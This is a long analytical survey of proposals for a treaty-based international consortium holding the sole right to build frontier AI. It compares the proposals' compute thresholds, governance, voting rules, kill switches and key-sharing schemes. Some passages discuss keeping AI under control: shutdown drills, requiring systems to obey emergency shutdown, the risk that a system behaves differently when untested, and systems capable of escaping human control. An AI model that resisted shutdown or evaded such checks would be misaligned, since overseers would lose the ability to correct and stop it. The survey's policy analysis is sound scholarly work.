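# Proposals for an international consortium with the exclusive right to develop frontier AI

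## What an exclusive international AI developer would be

An exclusive international AI developer would be a single organisation, created by states through a treaty, with the sole right to build the most powerful AI systems. Everyone else, including companies, universities, armies and governments, would have to keep their AI development within an agreed limit. No such organisation exists, but AI researchers and policy writers have discussed the idea seriously since 2023. Their proposals differ on who would own the organisation, who would vote in it and how long its monopoly would last.

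Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a competitive market favours unsafe systems, because some of the steps that make a system riskier, such as connecting it to the internet, also make it more capable and easier to sell. They add that testing a finished system comes too late if it can acquire dangerous abilities during training. They therefore propose moving development into one closely watched institution and outlawing it everywhere else.

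A design of this kind has three parts, which are a body that builds frontier AI, a ban on anyone else building it, and a way to enforce the ban. The body needs its own researchers, data centres and security because it builds AI systems rather than only advising on them. States have to impose the ban, because only they can forbid companies on their territory to build frontier AI. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that member states enforce the ban by ordering cloud-computing providers, which rent out the machines most AI companies use, to block any project above a set size, and by checking on one another.

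The parts depend on each other. Without the ban, the new body would be one more competitor, though perhaps a careful one. A ban without the body would be a moratorium, which some people prefer. If nobody can detect secret projects, the monopoly restrains only those who would have complied anyway. That could be worse than no monopoly, because cautious developers would stop while reckless ones continued.

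This mixture of joint research and enforcement sets the idea apart from most plans for international AI bodies. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) sorted dozens of proposals into seven models and kept joint research separate from the enforcement of restrictions. They note that a few research proposals add enforcement to shut out all other actors, which creates "a de facto or an explicit international monopoly".

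### What the monopoly would cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, answer medical questions and summarise a contract. The MAGIC proposal would not restrict narrow systems, which do a single job such as spotting fraud. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Because the frontier moves so quickly, an exclusive right to "frontier AI" could mean a right to whatever is most advanced at the time, or to everything beyond a fixed line. Treaty writers need a fixed line. The reserved frontier is the work beyond that line, which only the exclusive developer may do.

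Two other terms describe how capable AI might become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though authors set different thresholds. OpenAI's charter, which Hausenloy and colleagues quote, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition tests economic output, and the word "most" makes it a somewhat lower bar. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at virtually all intellectual tasks. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". A treaty that reserved only superintelligence for the international developer would let private companies build AGI, while one that reserved AGI would stop OpenAI from building the systems its charter describes.

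Neither word gives an inspector anything to measure before a system exists. Most proposals therefore regulate training compute. A developer trains a modern AI system by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, over and over, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. The sum is simple:

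training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

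Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain why so many authors use this measure. More training compute has tended to produce more capable systems (a pattern researchers call scaling laws), so a compute threshold works as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. Compute is also physical. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a drive, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and a small number of countries hold most of the supply chain that makes them. In 2023 the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors could gather enough chips for a leading model, and that the number was probably nearer 30, which a regulator can plausibly monitor.

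The measure is still a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable over time. Scaling laws are patterns in past results and are not guaranteed to hold. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that pace, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and might fall below a threshold that once covered it. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and would lower their threshold over time.

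Many proposals set only one threshold, above which a developer must satisfy a regulator. Designs with an exclusive developer usually add a higher one. The lower is the danger threshold and the higher is the moratorium threshold. Companies may develop AI between the two with official approval, but only the international body may develop AI above the moratorium threshold.

### Monopoly by law and monopoly by cost

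Advocates often compare the exclusive developer to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that CERN controls access to the Large Hadron Collider. They add that ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France, is too expensive and complex for any single nation to replicate.

International laboratories such as CERN are monopolies only in practice. No treaty forbids another country from building a bigger collider, but other countries have lacked the money or the will. An exclusive AI developer would have a legal monopoly, because the ban is meant to stop organisations that could afford to develop frontier AI and want to do so. CERN's history shows that states can pay for and run a large laboratory together, but it offers no guidance on how to make a rival close, which CERN never had to do.

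In AI, too, high costs might create a monopoly without a ban for a while, if the newest systems became so expensive that only a group of states could pay for them. But several private companies already build at the frontier, and the cost of any given capability falls quickly enough that latecomers can soon afford it. A monopoly based on cost alone would therefore last only a few years for each new system.

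A proposal labelled "CERN for AI" may or may not be exclusive. Maas and Villalobos describe one by Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, in which data and knowledge would flow freely among the participants, and another by the open-source group LAION for a shared supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says a CERN-like body for AI safety research would need data centres, networks, laboratories, steady funding and staff to manage relations with commercial laboratories, which Chatham House therefore assumes would continue to operate.

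### Operators and inspectorates

The other common comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An "IAEA for AI" would visit data centres and audit models while companies went on building them. An exclusive developer would train the models itself, just as CERN does its own work rather than inspecting that of others.

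An exclusive regime needs both functions, but different organisations can perform them. Ho and colleagues list "develop frontier AI" and "monitor compliance" as separate tasks and assign them to different institutions. A good reason to separate them is that a body that both built AI and policed the ban on its competitors would have an interest in finding violations, and no outside body would be checking its laboratory.

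### Where the idea came from

The idea predates the current AI boom. Maas and Villalobos trace one version to Daniel Dewey, who suggested a joint international project with a monopoly over hazardous AI development, modeled on the 1946 American plan for an international atomic authority. Dewey conceded that such a project might be politically intractable.

The idea reached a wide public in April 2023, when the British technology investor Ian Hogarth published the essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times. Hogarth called his proposal "the Island". Researchers who wanted to build AI of godlike power would have to work inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and companies could sell the results "off-island" only once the systems were provably safe. Hogarth cited CERN as evidence that governments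 can take the profit motive out of such research. The proposal is only a few sentences long and does not cover voting, ownership or inspection, but it includes both an exclusive body and a ban on development elsewhere. Two months later, the United Kingdom put Hogarth in charge of its new £100 million AI safety taskforce, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*.

In May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which gives little support to the idea of a single world project, though people sometimes cite it for that. They wrote that the leading efforts needed some coordination and gave two examples of how to achieve it. Major governments could set up a project that "many current efforts become part of", or everyone could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. The three did not propose banning work outside the joint project.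 They also called for an authority like the IAEA to inspect any effort above a certain threshold, which assumes there would be several such efforts.

They also argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. The same objection applies to an exclusive developer, because governments would need almost as much surveillance to stop every laboratory but one from building superintelligence.

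Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, followed in July. They set out four possible institutions: a commission to establish scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor them, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to develop or buy advanced systems and widen access to them, and a joint project for safety research. The Collaborative comes closest to an exclusive developer, and they cited Hogarth's essay among the proposals behind it, but they did not give it a monopoly. They hoped that a neutral coalition with powerful AI would make it less dangerous for any state to fall behind in the race, and that its experts could start work early on threats from other developers' systems. In both cases they assumed that other developers would exist. They were also unsure that the Collaborative could work, because systems strong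 enough to protect the world against dangerous AI would be dangerous to share.

The MAGIC paper, published in October, combined earlier ideas into a proposal for one international laboratory as the only legal developer of advanced AI, with a global moratorium on everyone else. The paper acknowledges that it does not address whether states would agree to this or what laws it would require. In November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out a draft treaty for such a moratorium. In its introduction, Hogarth's warning, the institutions proposed by Ho and colleagues, and MAGIC read as successive steps in one argument, which makes them look more closely connected than they were. Of the three 2023 texts that came before MAGIC, only Hogarth's would have made rival development illegal.

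### The position in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among several companies competing at the frontier. No exclusive developer exists, and no treaty reserves any AI work for one. Recent initiatives lean towards inspection or self-regulation. In September, twenty countries and the European Union, without the United States and China, asked the United Nations for a watchdog to verify compliance (Linford, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*, 2026). The three companies were meanwhile planning an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). At the end of November, Altman and Brockman asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits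 on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Their proposal is closer to the speed limit in their 2023 text than to the joint project.

There are four competing positions on what should come next. Supporters of a single safety-focused laboratory, modelled on MAGIC, want the world's states to create one developer together and end all other work beyond the limit. Supporters of a US-led consortium would also give one body the exclusive right, but the United States would lead it and its partners would hold shares and weighted votes. Advocates of prohibition would stop the work first and take up a joint project later, if at all; Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* sets out their case. Others would keep several developers and bind them all to common rules. They include the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit whose plan would delay superintelligence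 to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

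## One safety-focused laboratory for the world

The case for a single world laboratory starts from the claim that it is too late to test an AI system once it has been built. Hausenloy and colleagues compare AI with biological weapons, which governments regulate without waiting for someone to build one.

Nobody understands a model's internal computations well enough to predict which abilities it will develop, and developers have discovered some abilities only after releasing a model to millions of users. Someone therefore has to monitor each large training run and be able to stop it. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that this requires a single laboratory.

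Inspectors with the same power to abort could work in the data centres of several companies, so the earlier steps do not by themselves justify a single laboratory. The further argument is about competition. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs carry a "safety tax" and that the designs proposed so far could not compete with an ordinary model given more computing power. Even if every company had inspectors, customers would prefer the ordinary model until an inspector found something wrong with it. Their precedent is unleaded petrol, which was the weaker product at first and won partly because governments restricted leaded petrol. A ban on ordinary frontier training would protect safer AI from competition in the same way. This reasoning depends on the tax being large. If it turned out to be small, common rules could make every company adopt safe designs, and the monopoly would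 lose much of its purpose.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who would have to prove a model safe before building it. The paper first appeared in 2023, with Akash Wasil as co-author, as advice for that November's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The AI company Anthropic had just published a voluntary policy of testing its models for dangerous abilities as they grew. Miotti objects that such policies presume a model safe until a tester shows otherwise, whereas the builder of a nuclear reactor has to show in advance that the risk is acceptable. Testers look for known dangers, and nobody has a complete list, so a model with a dangerous ability that no tester had thought of would pass under a voluntary policy. Miotti concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe, so the rule would at first stop nearly everything it covered.

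### Rebuild first, expand later

MAGIC's exclusive right would cover training runs above an initial threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Much safety research could continue elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that outsiders might study how models work internally, or how to prove limits on their behaviour, perhaps with remote access to MAGIC's computers through a monitored "compute bank".

MAGIC would start with models as capable as the largest in existence, which in 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4. Its researchers would look for a different design with the same abilities, one that people could inspect and prove safe, instead of training a bigger model. They would make the new design more capable only after they had succeeded, and then slowly. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

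The proposal depends on what counts as proof of safety, which Hausenloy and colleagues do not define. They admit there is little empirical evidence for safer designs, but mention two candidates. "Cognitive emulation" would imitate human-like reasoning so that people could predict a system's limits. The "open agency" model would separate the part of a system that represents the world from the parts that plan and act. They also argue that safe human-level intelligence is possible because humans have not wiped themselves out. This argument does not show how to build such a system, or that systems far above the human level would be safe.

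A proof might be decades away, or might never come, and MAGIC could spend its existence on the rebuilding stage. Its designers would think the rule was working, but member governments that had closed down an industry and paid for a laboratory might disagree. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that people would give in. It cites Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, and says that after three failed safety tests an international project would go ahead on the fourth attempt because another delay would be embarrassing.

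Some of MAGIC's discoveries could be dangerous to share. For example, if its researchers found a way to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller model, anyone who applied the same method to the largest models could get something far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. The laboratory might then have to withhold some of the safety work that outsiders most needed.

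A MAGIC founded today would also have to either start with models much stronger than GPT-4 or choose an older model and leave the stronger ones in commercial use. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote about new training runs but did not work out what should happen to models that companies had already trained.

### A closed laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be among the most secure places on Earth. It would keep its sensitive computers off the internet and control entry with guards, cameras and biometric locks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, so few people would know the whole programme, and would accept strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison. Scientists who left could not take similar jobs elsewhere.

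Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. This American programme built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. It kept the secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union during the project. A trained model would be an even more attractive target, because a thief would need only enough computers to run it, while building a bomb from a stolen design also requires plutonium and factories.

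The laboratory would also need a politically neutral home. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China.

They concede that one secretive centre might make slower progress than many groups trying different approaches. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Scientists at one site could then challenge another site's safety claims, which would be valuable because few outsiders could enter the organisation. But each extra site would add to the risk of a model leaking.

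Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in support of the network, but his *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* has a different purpose. It presents such a network as a "plan B" in case regulation is not foolproof and dangerous AI appears anyway. MAGIC's fallback assumes that the ban holds, and concerns only how to organise research under it.

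### Many members, few insiders

Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to join the ban, which would leave fewer places where a forbidden project could set up. The United States and China could lead the project, with an early promise that any country may join. Only a few people would enter the most sensitive parts of the laboratory, since each new scientist would add a security risk. MAGIC would select staff for their expertise, check them for conflicts of interest and security problems, and balance nationalities as far as possible. A country could therefore be a member for years without any of its citizens working on the most advanced research.

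In return, each member would get a share of the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to come from narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A discovery costs almost nothing to copy, so MAGIC could give it to every member after checking that it was safe to release.

General-purpose systems would come later, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect them to automate a large fraction of the economic tasks people do now. Members would then have to share the gains fairly, but the proposal includes no formula for doing so. Sharing these gains would be much harder than sharing discoveries. Every country can use the same cure for a disease, but governments would compete over tax revenue, jobs and who received the new systems first. A member with nobody inside the laboratory would also have trouble finding out what there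 was to share.

The historical precedents in the MAGIC paper are of limited help. Hausenloy and colleagues credit TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, with letting developing countries produce life-saving medicines. But TRIPS also obliges countries to protect drug patents, and developing countries had to fight for the exceptions. A better precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That ban was bearable because manufacturers could switch to substitutes, whereas MAGIC would ban the existing technology first and then try to invent the substitute.

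Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside and describe only how the process might begin, with the United States and a few other countries imposing moratoria at home and later turning them into a treaty. Under Miotti's timetable, a second summit would consider the treaty six months after the British one, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year, by November 2024, but they did not sign.

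### Developer, rule-maker and policeman

In *Taking control*, Miotti proposes that MAGIC do much more than run a laboratory. It would set and update the compute limits, decide how much risk is acceptable, and certify the national regulators that license companies working between the danger and moratorium thresholds. It would also help to prevent illegal projects and maintain an emergency shutdown system.

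This system, which Miotti calls a "kill switch", consists mostly of people and procedures. Government officials would watch for signs of danger and raise an alarm with MAGIC and other authorities. Regulators would then order a developer or a cloud company to end a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would rehearse every few months. In one suggested drill, they would imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT let users mount highly dangerous cyberattacks, and have OpenAI take the service down for a few minutes.

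Giving all these jobs to one organisation has practical advantages. The people building the strongest systems would probably be the first to learn that a new method had made a compute limit too generous. A separate regulator might struggle to recruit staff who understood frontier AI if only one laboratory developed it. A single chain of command would also save time in an emergency.

But nearly all of these powers would affect MAGIC's own position. It could extend its monopoly by lowering the moratorium threshold. It could shut down a country's more advanced commercial projects by refusing to certify the national regulator. Companies would have to convince an outside official that their systems were safe, while MAGIC could proceed once its own researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence". The leaders would depend on the researchers to explain that evidence. The leaders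 could in principle order MAGIC to stop, but MAGIC itself would maintain the emergency system.

The same problem arose in US nuclear regulation. Miotti cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for setting firm limits on risk. Congress created it in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, after critics had complained for years that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

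Some designs divide the work among several bodies. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop very high-risk AI, while separate bodies would set standards and settle disputes. Nobody, including the laboratory, could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures were possible, so the laboratory would face a limit it had not chosen. The standards agency would still need information from the laboratory, because no one else would have direct experience of the most advanced systems.

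### GUARD and IAIGO

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, changed the order of events. Countries would first adopt national measures meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. These include bans on AI that improves other AI and on systems capable of escaping human control, together with licences for large models. International institutions would follow, including a joint research project called GUARD. Researchers would develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control only in a final phase. Miotti explained the plan in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

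GUARD keeps MAGIC's combination of a shared project and a ban on rivals, but it would require governments to accept the restrictions before the laboratory could offer them anything. This makes the ban less dependent on the laboratory's success, but it also removes one of MAGIC's main incentives to join. It also brings the plan closer to the view that prohibition should come first.

Joel Christoph of the European University Institute proposed a much more elaborate organisation in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (2024). This United Nations body would enforce a moratorium on "unauthorized" AGI development, coordinate a joint research programme and oversee the use of what the programme produced. Christoph defines AGI as AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level in several cognitive domains. The report also gives a threshold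 for training runs that works out at about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of MAGIC's limit.

IAIGO's programme would include the leading existing projects, and companies would still have opportunities to sell what they made. The exclusive right would therefore belong to a programme, possibly spread across many laboratories. The right would be less exclusive the more freely IAIGO authorised others outside the programme to develop frontier AI.

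Christoph tries to resolve the conflict between IAIGO's roles by dividing them among separate bodies. A General Assembly would set policy, an Executive Council would enforce it, a Scientific Advisory Board would approve research, and an Ethics and Equity Commission would write ethical guidelines. A tribunal of nine judges would hear final appeals. The division is incomplete because IAIGO would still regulate some of its own decision-makers and funders. Company leaders would sit on the Council, researchers from firms such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind would sit on the Board, and leading technology companies would help pay for research and monitoring.

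Votes in the Assembly would depend largely on a country's AI capability:

| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
| Countries with advanced AI | 100 each, plus more for technological contributions |
| Second tier | 50 each, plus more for population |
| Third tier | 25 each |
| Companies and civil society groups | 200 between them |

Companies and civil society groups would together have as many votes as eight third-tier countries. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of all votes, and no member or coalition could hold more than 40 per cent. Taken literally, these rules contradict each other, since any group that reaches two-thirds is a coalition with more than 40 per cent. If the cap applied only to permanent alliances, an alliance with 40 per cent of the votes could still block every critical decision, because blocking takes only a little over a third.

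Christoph also replaces MAGIC's demand for proof with numerical tests. Before release, a system would have to stay within its ethical constraints in more than 99.99 per cent of 10,000 test scenarios, respond safely to 99 per cent of hostile inputs and shut down at every emergency command. Independent auditors would then observe it for at least three months.

These standards sound stricter than they are. More than 99.99 per cent of 10,000 means no failures at all, but a perfect score still leaves room for error. A statistical rule of thumb says that after *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

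3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003, or 300 failures per million decisions

Even that estimate assumes that the scenarios resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The standard for hostile inputs is weaker still, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a one per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is about 63 per cent.

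In a crisis, the Council's chair and two deputies could order a shutdown of high-risk systems or restrict access to computing power worldwide. The full Council would review the decision within 48 hours. Quick action may be necessary, but this arrangement would give three people exceptional power over the world's computers. Christoph relies on the UN Security Council to deal with defiant states, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

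Christoph recognises that major powers might refuse to take part, and suggests offering them senior roles and gradual entry. The organisation would take five to seven years to become fully operational, and the restrictions would have to work in the meantime for the moratorium to have much effect.

### Keeping the off-switch outside the laboratory

A 2026 proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), would give other states the means to stop the exclusive developer. Its central organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few monitored sites and supervise all frontier research there. The organisation would control the computers that run finished models as well as those that train new ones, because a growing share of AI's capability comes from giving models more computing power when they run.

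The proposal models the organisation's early structure on the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the coal and steel industries of six countries in the 1950s. An executive could act quickly, while member states kept a check on it. The organisation could use its own advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences against attack.

The organisation would enforce the rules by cutting off a violator's access to advanced models and, in serious cases, to computing power. Member states would have a separate remote switch to shut down the data centres, which a minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could use without the organisation's agreement. If the switch failed, an individual state could attack a site with missiles. MSADS would place data centres far from cities partly for this reason.

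This threat extends the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, describes MAIM as using the threat of preventive sabotage to deter any state from aggressively pursuing AI dominance. In MSADS, the threat would also apply to the international developer.

The minority switch does address MAGIC's conflict of roles, because someone who gained control of the laboratory would not automatically control the means of stopping it. But the 30 per cent rule would let a bloc of states halt the work to win concessions on other issues. The switch would also have to work against an organisation that held most of the world's advanced chips and the strongest AI, and so had the best chance of disabling it. The plan therefore depends heavily on the missiles.

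*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this kind of deterrence could be dangerous because states would find it difficult to tell when a rival's AI had reached a critical point. They might threaten war over ambiguous evidence and misread what the other side was doing. Joint monitoring under MSADS should reduce that uncertainty once the system is in place. Before then, under the proposal, countries such as France and Britain would announce deliberately vague thresholds for intervention to press others into joining. States would be making threats without joint monitoring during that period, which is close to the situation the critics fear.

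MSADS expresses uncertainty about whether the approach would do more good than harm, and does not claim to have solved company resistance or concentrated power. If the major powers do not adopt the approach before AI can do a substantial share of AI research, MSADS's second choice is for a US-led alliance of democracies to pool its computing power and researchers in one large project.

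## A US-led consortium with shares and weighted votes

The plans for a single world laboratory would require the United States to give up its lead in AI to an organisation it did not control. The philosopher William MacAskill assumes it would refuse. His alternative, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would give the United States 52 per cent of the shares in an international developer and control of its everyday decisions. Allies would have a say only in the most important decisions. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s.

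The project would aim to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit while preventing destructive uses. It would build AGI first and superintelligence later. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. China could also buy shares, but MacAskill presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. He concedes that this group is unjust to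 most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

MAGIC would employ its own scientists, whereas Intelsat for AGI would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop models that the project would own. Using contractors would let the project start quickly with experienced staff, but its governors would rely on those contractors to tell them what the models could do.

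### Speeding up in order to slow down

Once AI can do AI research, each generation of systems would help build a better one, and capability might rise very quickly. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. MacAskill wants at least a short monopoly because a developer with close rivals would find it hard to stop during one, and he thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

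A pause at that point might achieve more than a pause today, because AI systems could do much of the safety research. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill argues that these systems would not have to be perfectly aligned with human aims. If they were only about as capable as people, their developers could probably control them or pay them to cooperate. The argument fails if the systems become more capable than people before anyone decides to pause.

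With a monopoly, the project could also hold back dangerous military or commercial uses without losing customers to a competitor, and it could more easily protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

To get well ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues cited, a tenfold saving in compute every two years, a rival whose computing power stayed the same would need roughly this long to catch up:

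years of lead ≈ 2 × log₁₀(how many times larger the run is)

A training run ten times larger would therefore give a lead of two years, and one three times larger would give a lead of about one year. A rival that bought more chips or stole the weights would catch up sooner.

Larger runs would also bring AGI forward. MacAskill would gladly accept that in return for more control over when development stops and starts. Hausenloy and colleagues would instead hold capability steady until someone had proved a design safe. MacAskill also wants the consortium to begin fairly soon, because he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Governments might refuse to put that much, let alone $10 trillion, into a single project. Governments could help in other ways, for example by ordering chips years in advance and commissioning power stations.

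The weakness of this bargain is that the acceleration would come first and the pause might never follow. Forethought's earlier note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that governments that centralise AI development to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

### How the votes add up

Under the Forethought plan, a country's votes would depend on its shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", mainly those that respect the limit on training. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies could buy these shares and collect profits but could not vote.

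Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give a model and when to release it, would need two thirds. The American stake looks well short of that, but shares owned by companies would drop out of the count. If *c* is the percentage of shares that countries buy from the 23 per cent on sale, then:

US share of the votes = 52 ÷ (77 + *c*)

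If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, just over two thirds. It would have the same share of the votes on the first day, before companies had bought any shares, unless the rules counted unsold shares in the total.

| Percentage bought by countries | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
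| 0 | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| 1 | 78 | 66.7% | none |
| 10 | 87 | 59.8% | 6 |
| 23 | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |

Other countries would therefore have to buy more than one percentage point to bring the United States below two thirds. If they bought all 23 points, the United States could still reach two thirds with the support of the eight other founders, who would have 15 votes.

These figures are correct only if the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes, which the plan does not make clear. Without those votes, the United States would start with 52/67 of the votes, or 77.6 per cent, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 points to bring that below two thirds.

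The main text of the plan also requires at least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The United States would need five other founders to agree with it. There are only four other Five Eyes countries, so at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have to agree too. Any four founders could block a decision, however few shares they held.

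The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. If companies held the shares on sale, the United States could make every major decision alone. It could choose the contractor, decide which countries were in good standing, relax the rules meant to prevent a model from being loyal to a single country, and amend the treaty. Excluding a willing investor is also a major decision, so the United States, with 67.5 per cent at the outset, could turn away any country whose purchase would take it below two thirds.

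The omission may be an oversight in a draft that MacAskill calls work in progress, and adding one sentence would fix it. Another fix would be to adopt a voting rule like Intelsat's. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes but needed another 12.5 per cent from other members for important decisions. Such a rule would require allied support even if the United States had more than two thirds of the votes.

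The founders' test would still cover only major decisions. MacAskill argues that a coalition is safer than one democracy because few democratic leaders want authoritarian power, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. But with 52 per cent of the votes, the United States would decide every simple majority vote alone, so his argument applies only to decisions that need its partners' consent.

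### Shared switches and split keys

Voting rules would be of little use if the United States ignored them, and MacAskill worries that it might take over the data centres once the project had built AGI. The Forethought plan therefore puts half of them in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres.

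The plan does not specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. If one founder could, New Zealand could stop the whole project over an unrelated dispute. If several had to agree, the United States might have time to disable the switches. MacAskill admits in Forethought's footnotes that the United States might reject the switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those, so the United States could keep using its own.

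The plan would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of what was needed to unlock them, if this proves technically feasible. Six of the nine would have to cooperate. MacAskill mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that uses a curve to hide a key. For this arrangement, a computer would pick a random polynomial of degree five:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder would receive one point on the curve. Six points determine a polynomial of degree five, so any six founders could work out the key. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders would learn nothing about it.

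The split key protects a model in storage, but the computers running it ordinarily need the unlocked weights. Once six founders had approved a model's use in an American data centre, officials there might copy it. Preventing this would also require secure hardware or trusted guards. The draft treaty omits the split key and the kill switches and keeps only the division of the data centres.

### A ban or a licence

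In MacAskill's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. But the draft treaty in the Forethought plan would let members train a model above the treaty's initial limit of 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could check that the model would not gain the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research. The project's monopoly would thus be mainly a power to license such training.

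MacAskill gives the reason in a companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He considers automated AI research the most worrying ability because it could set off an intelligence explosion. AI systems that do forecasting or policy analysis, by contrast, could help governments cope with one. A ban on all large training runs would hold back the helpful systems along with the dangerous ones, and he admits that his earlier proposals overlooked this.

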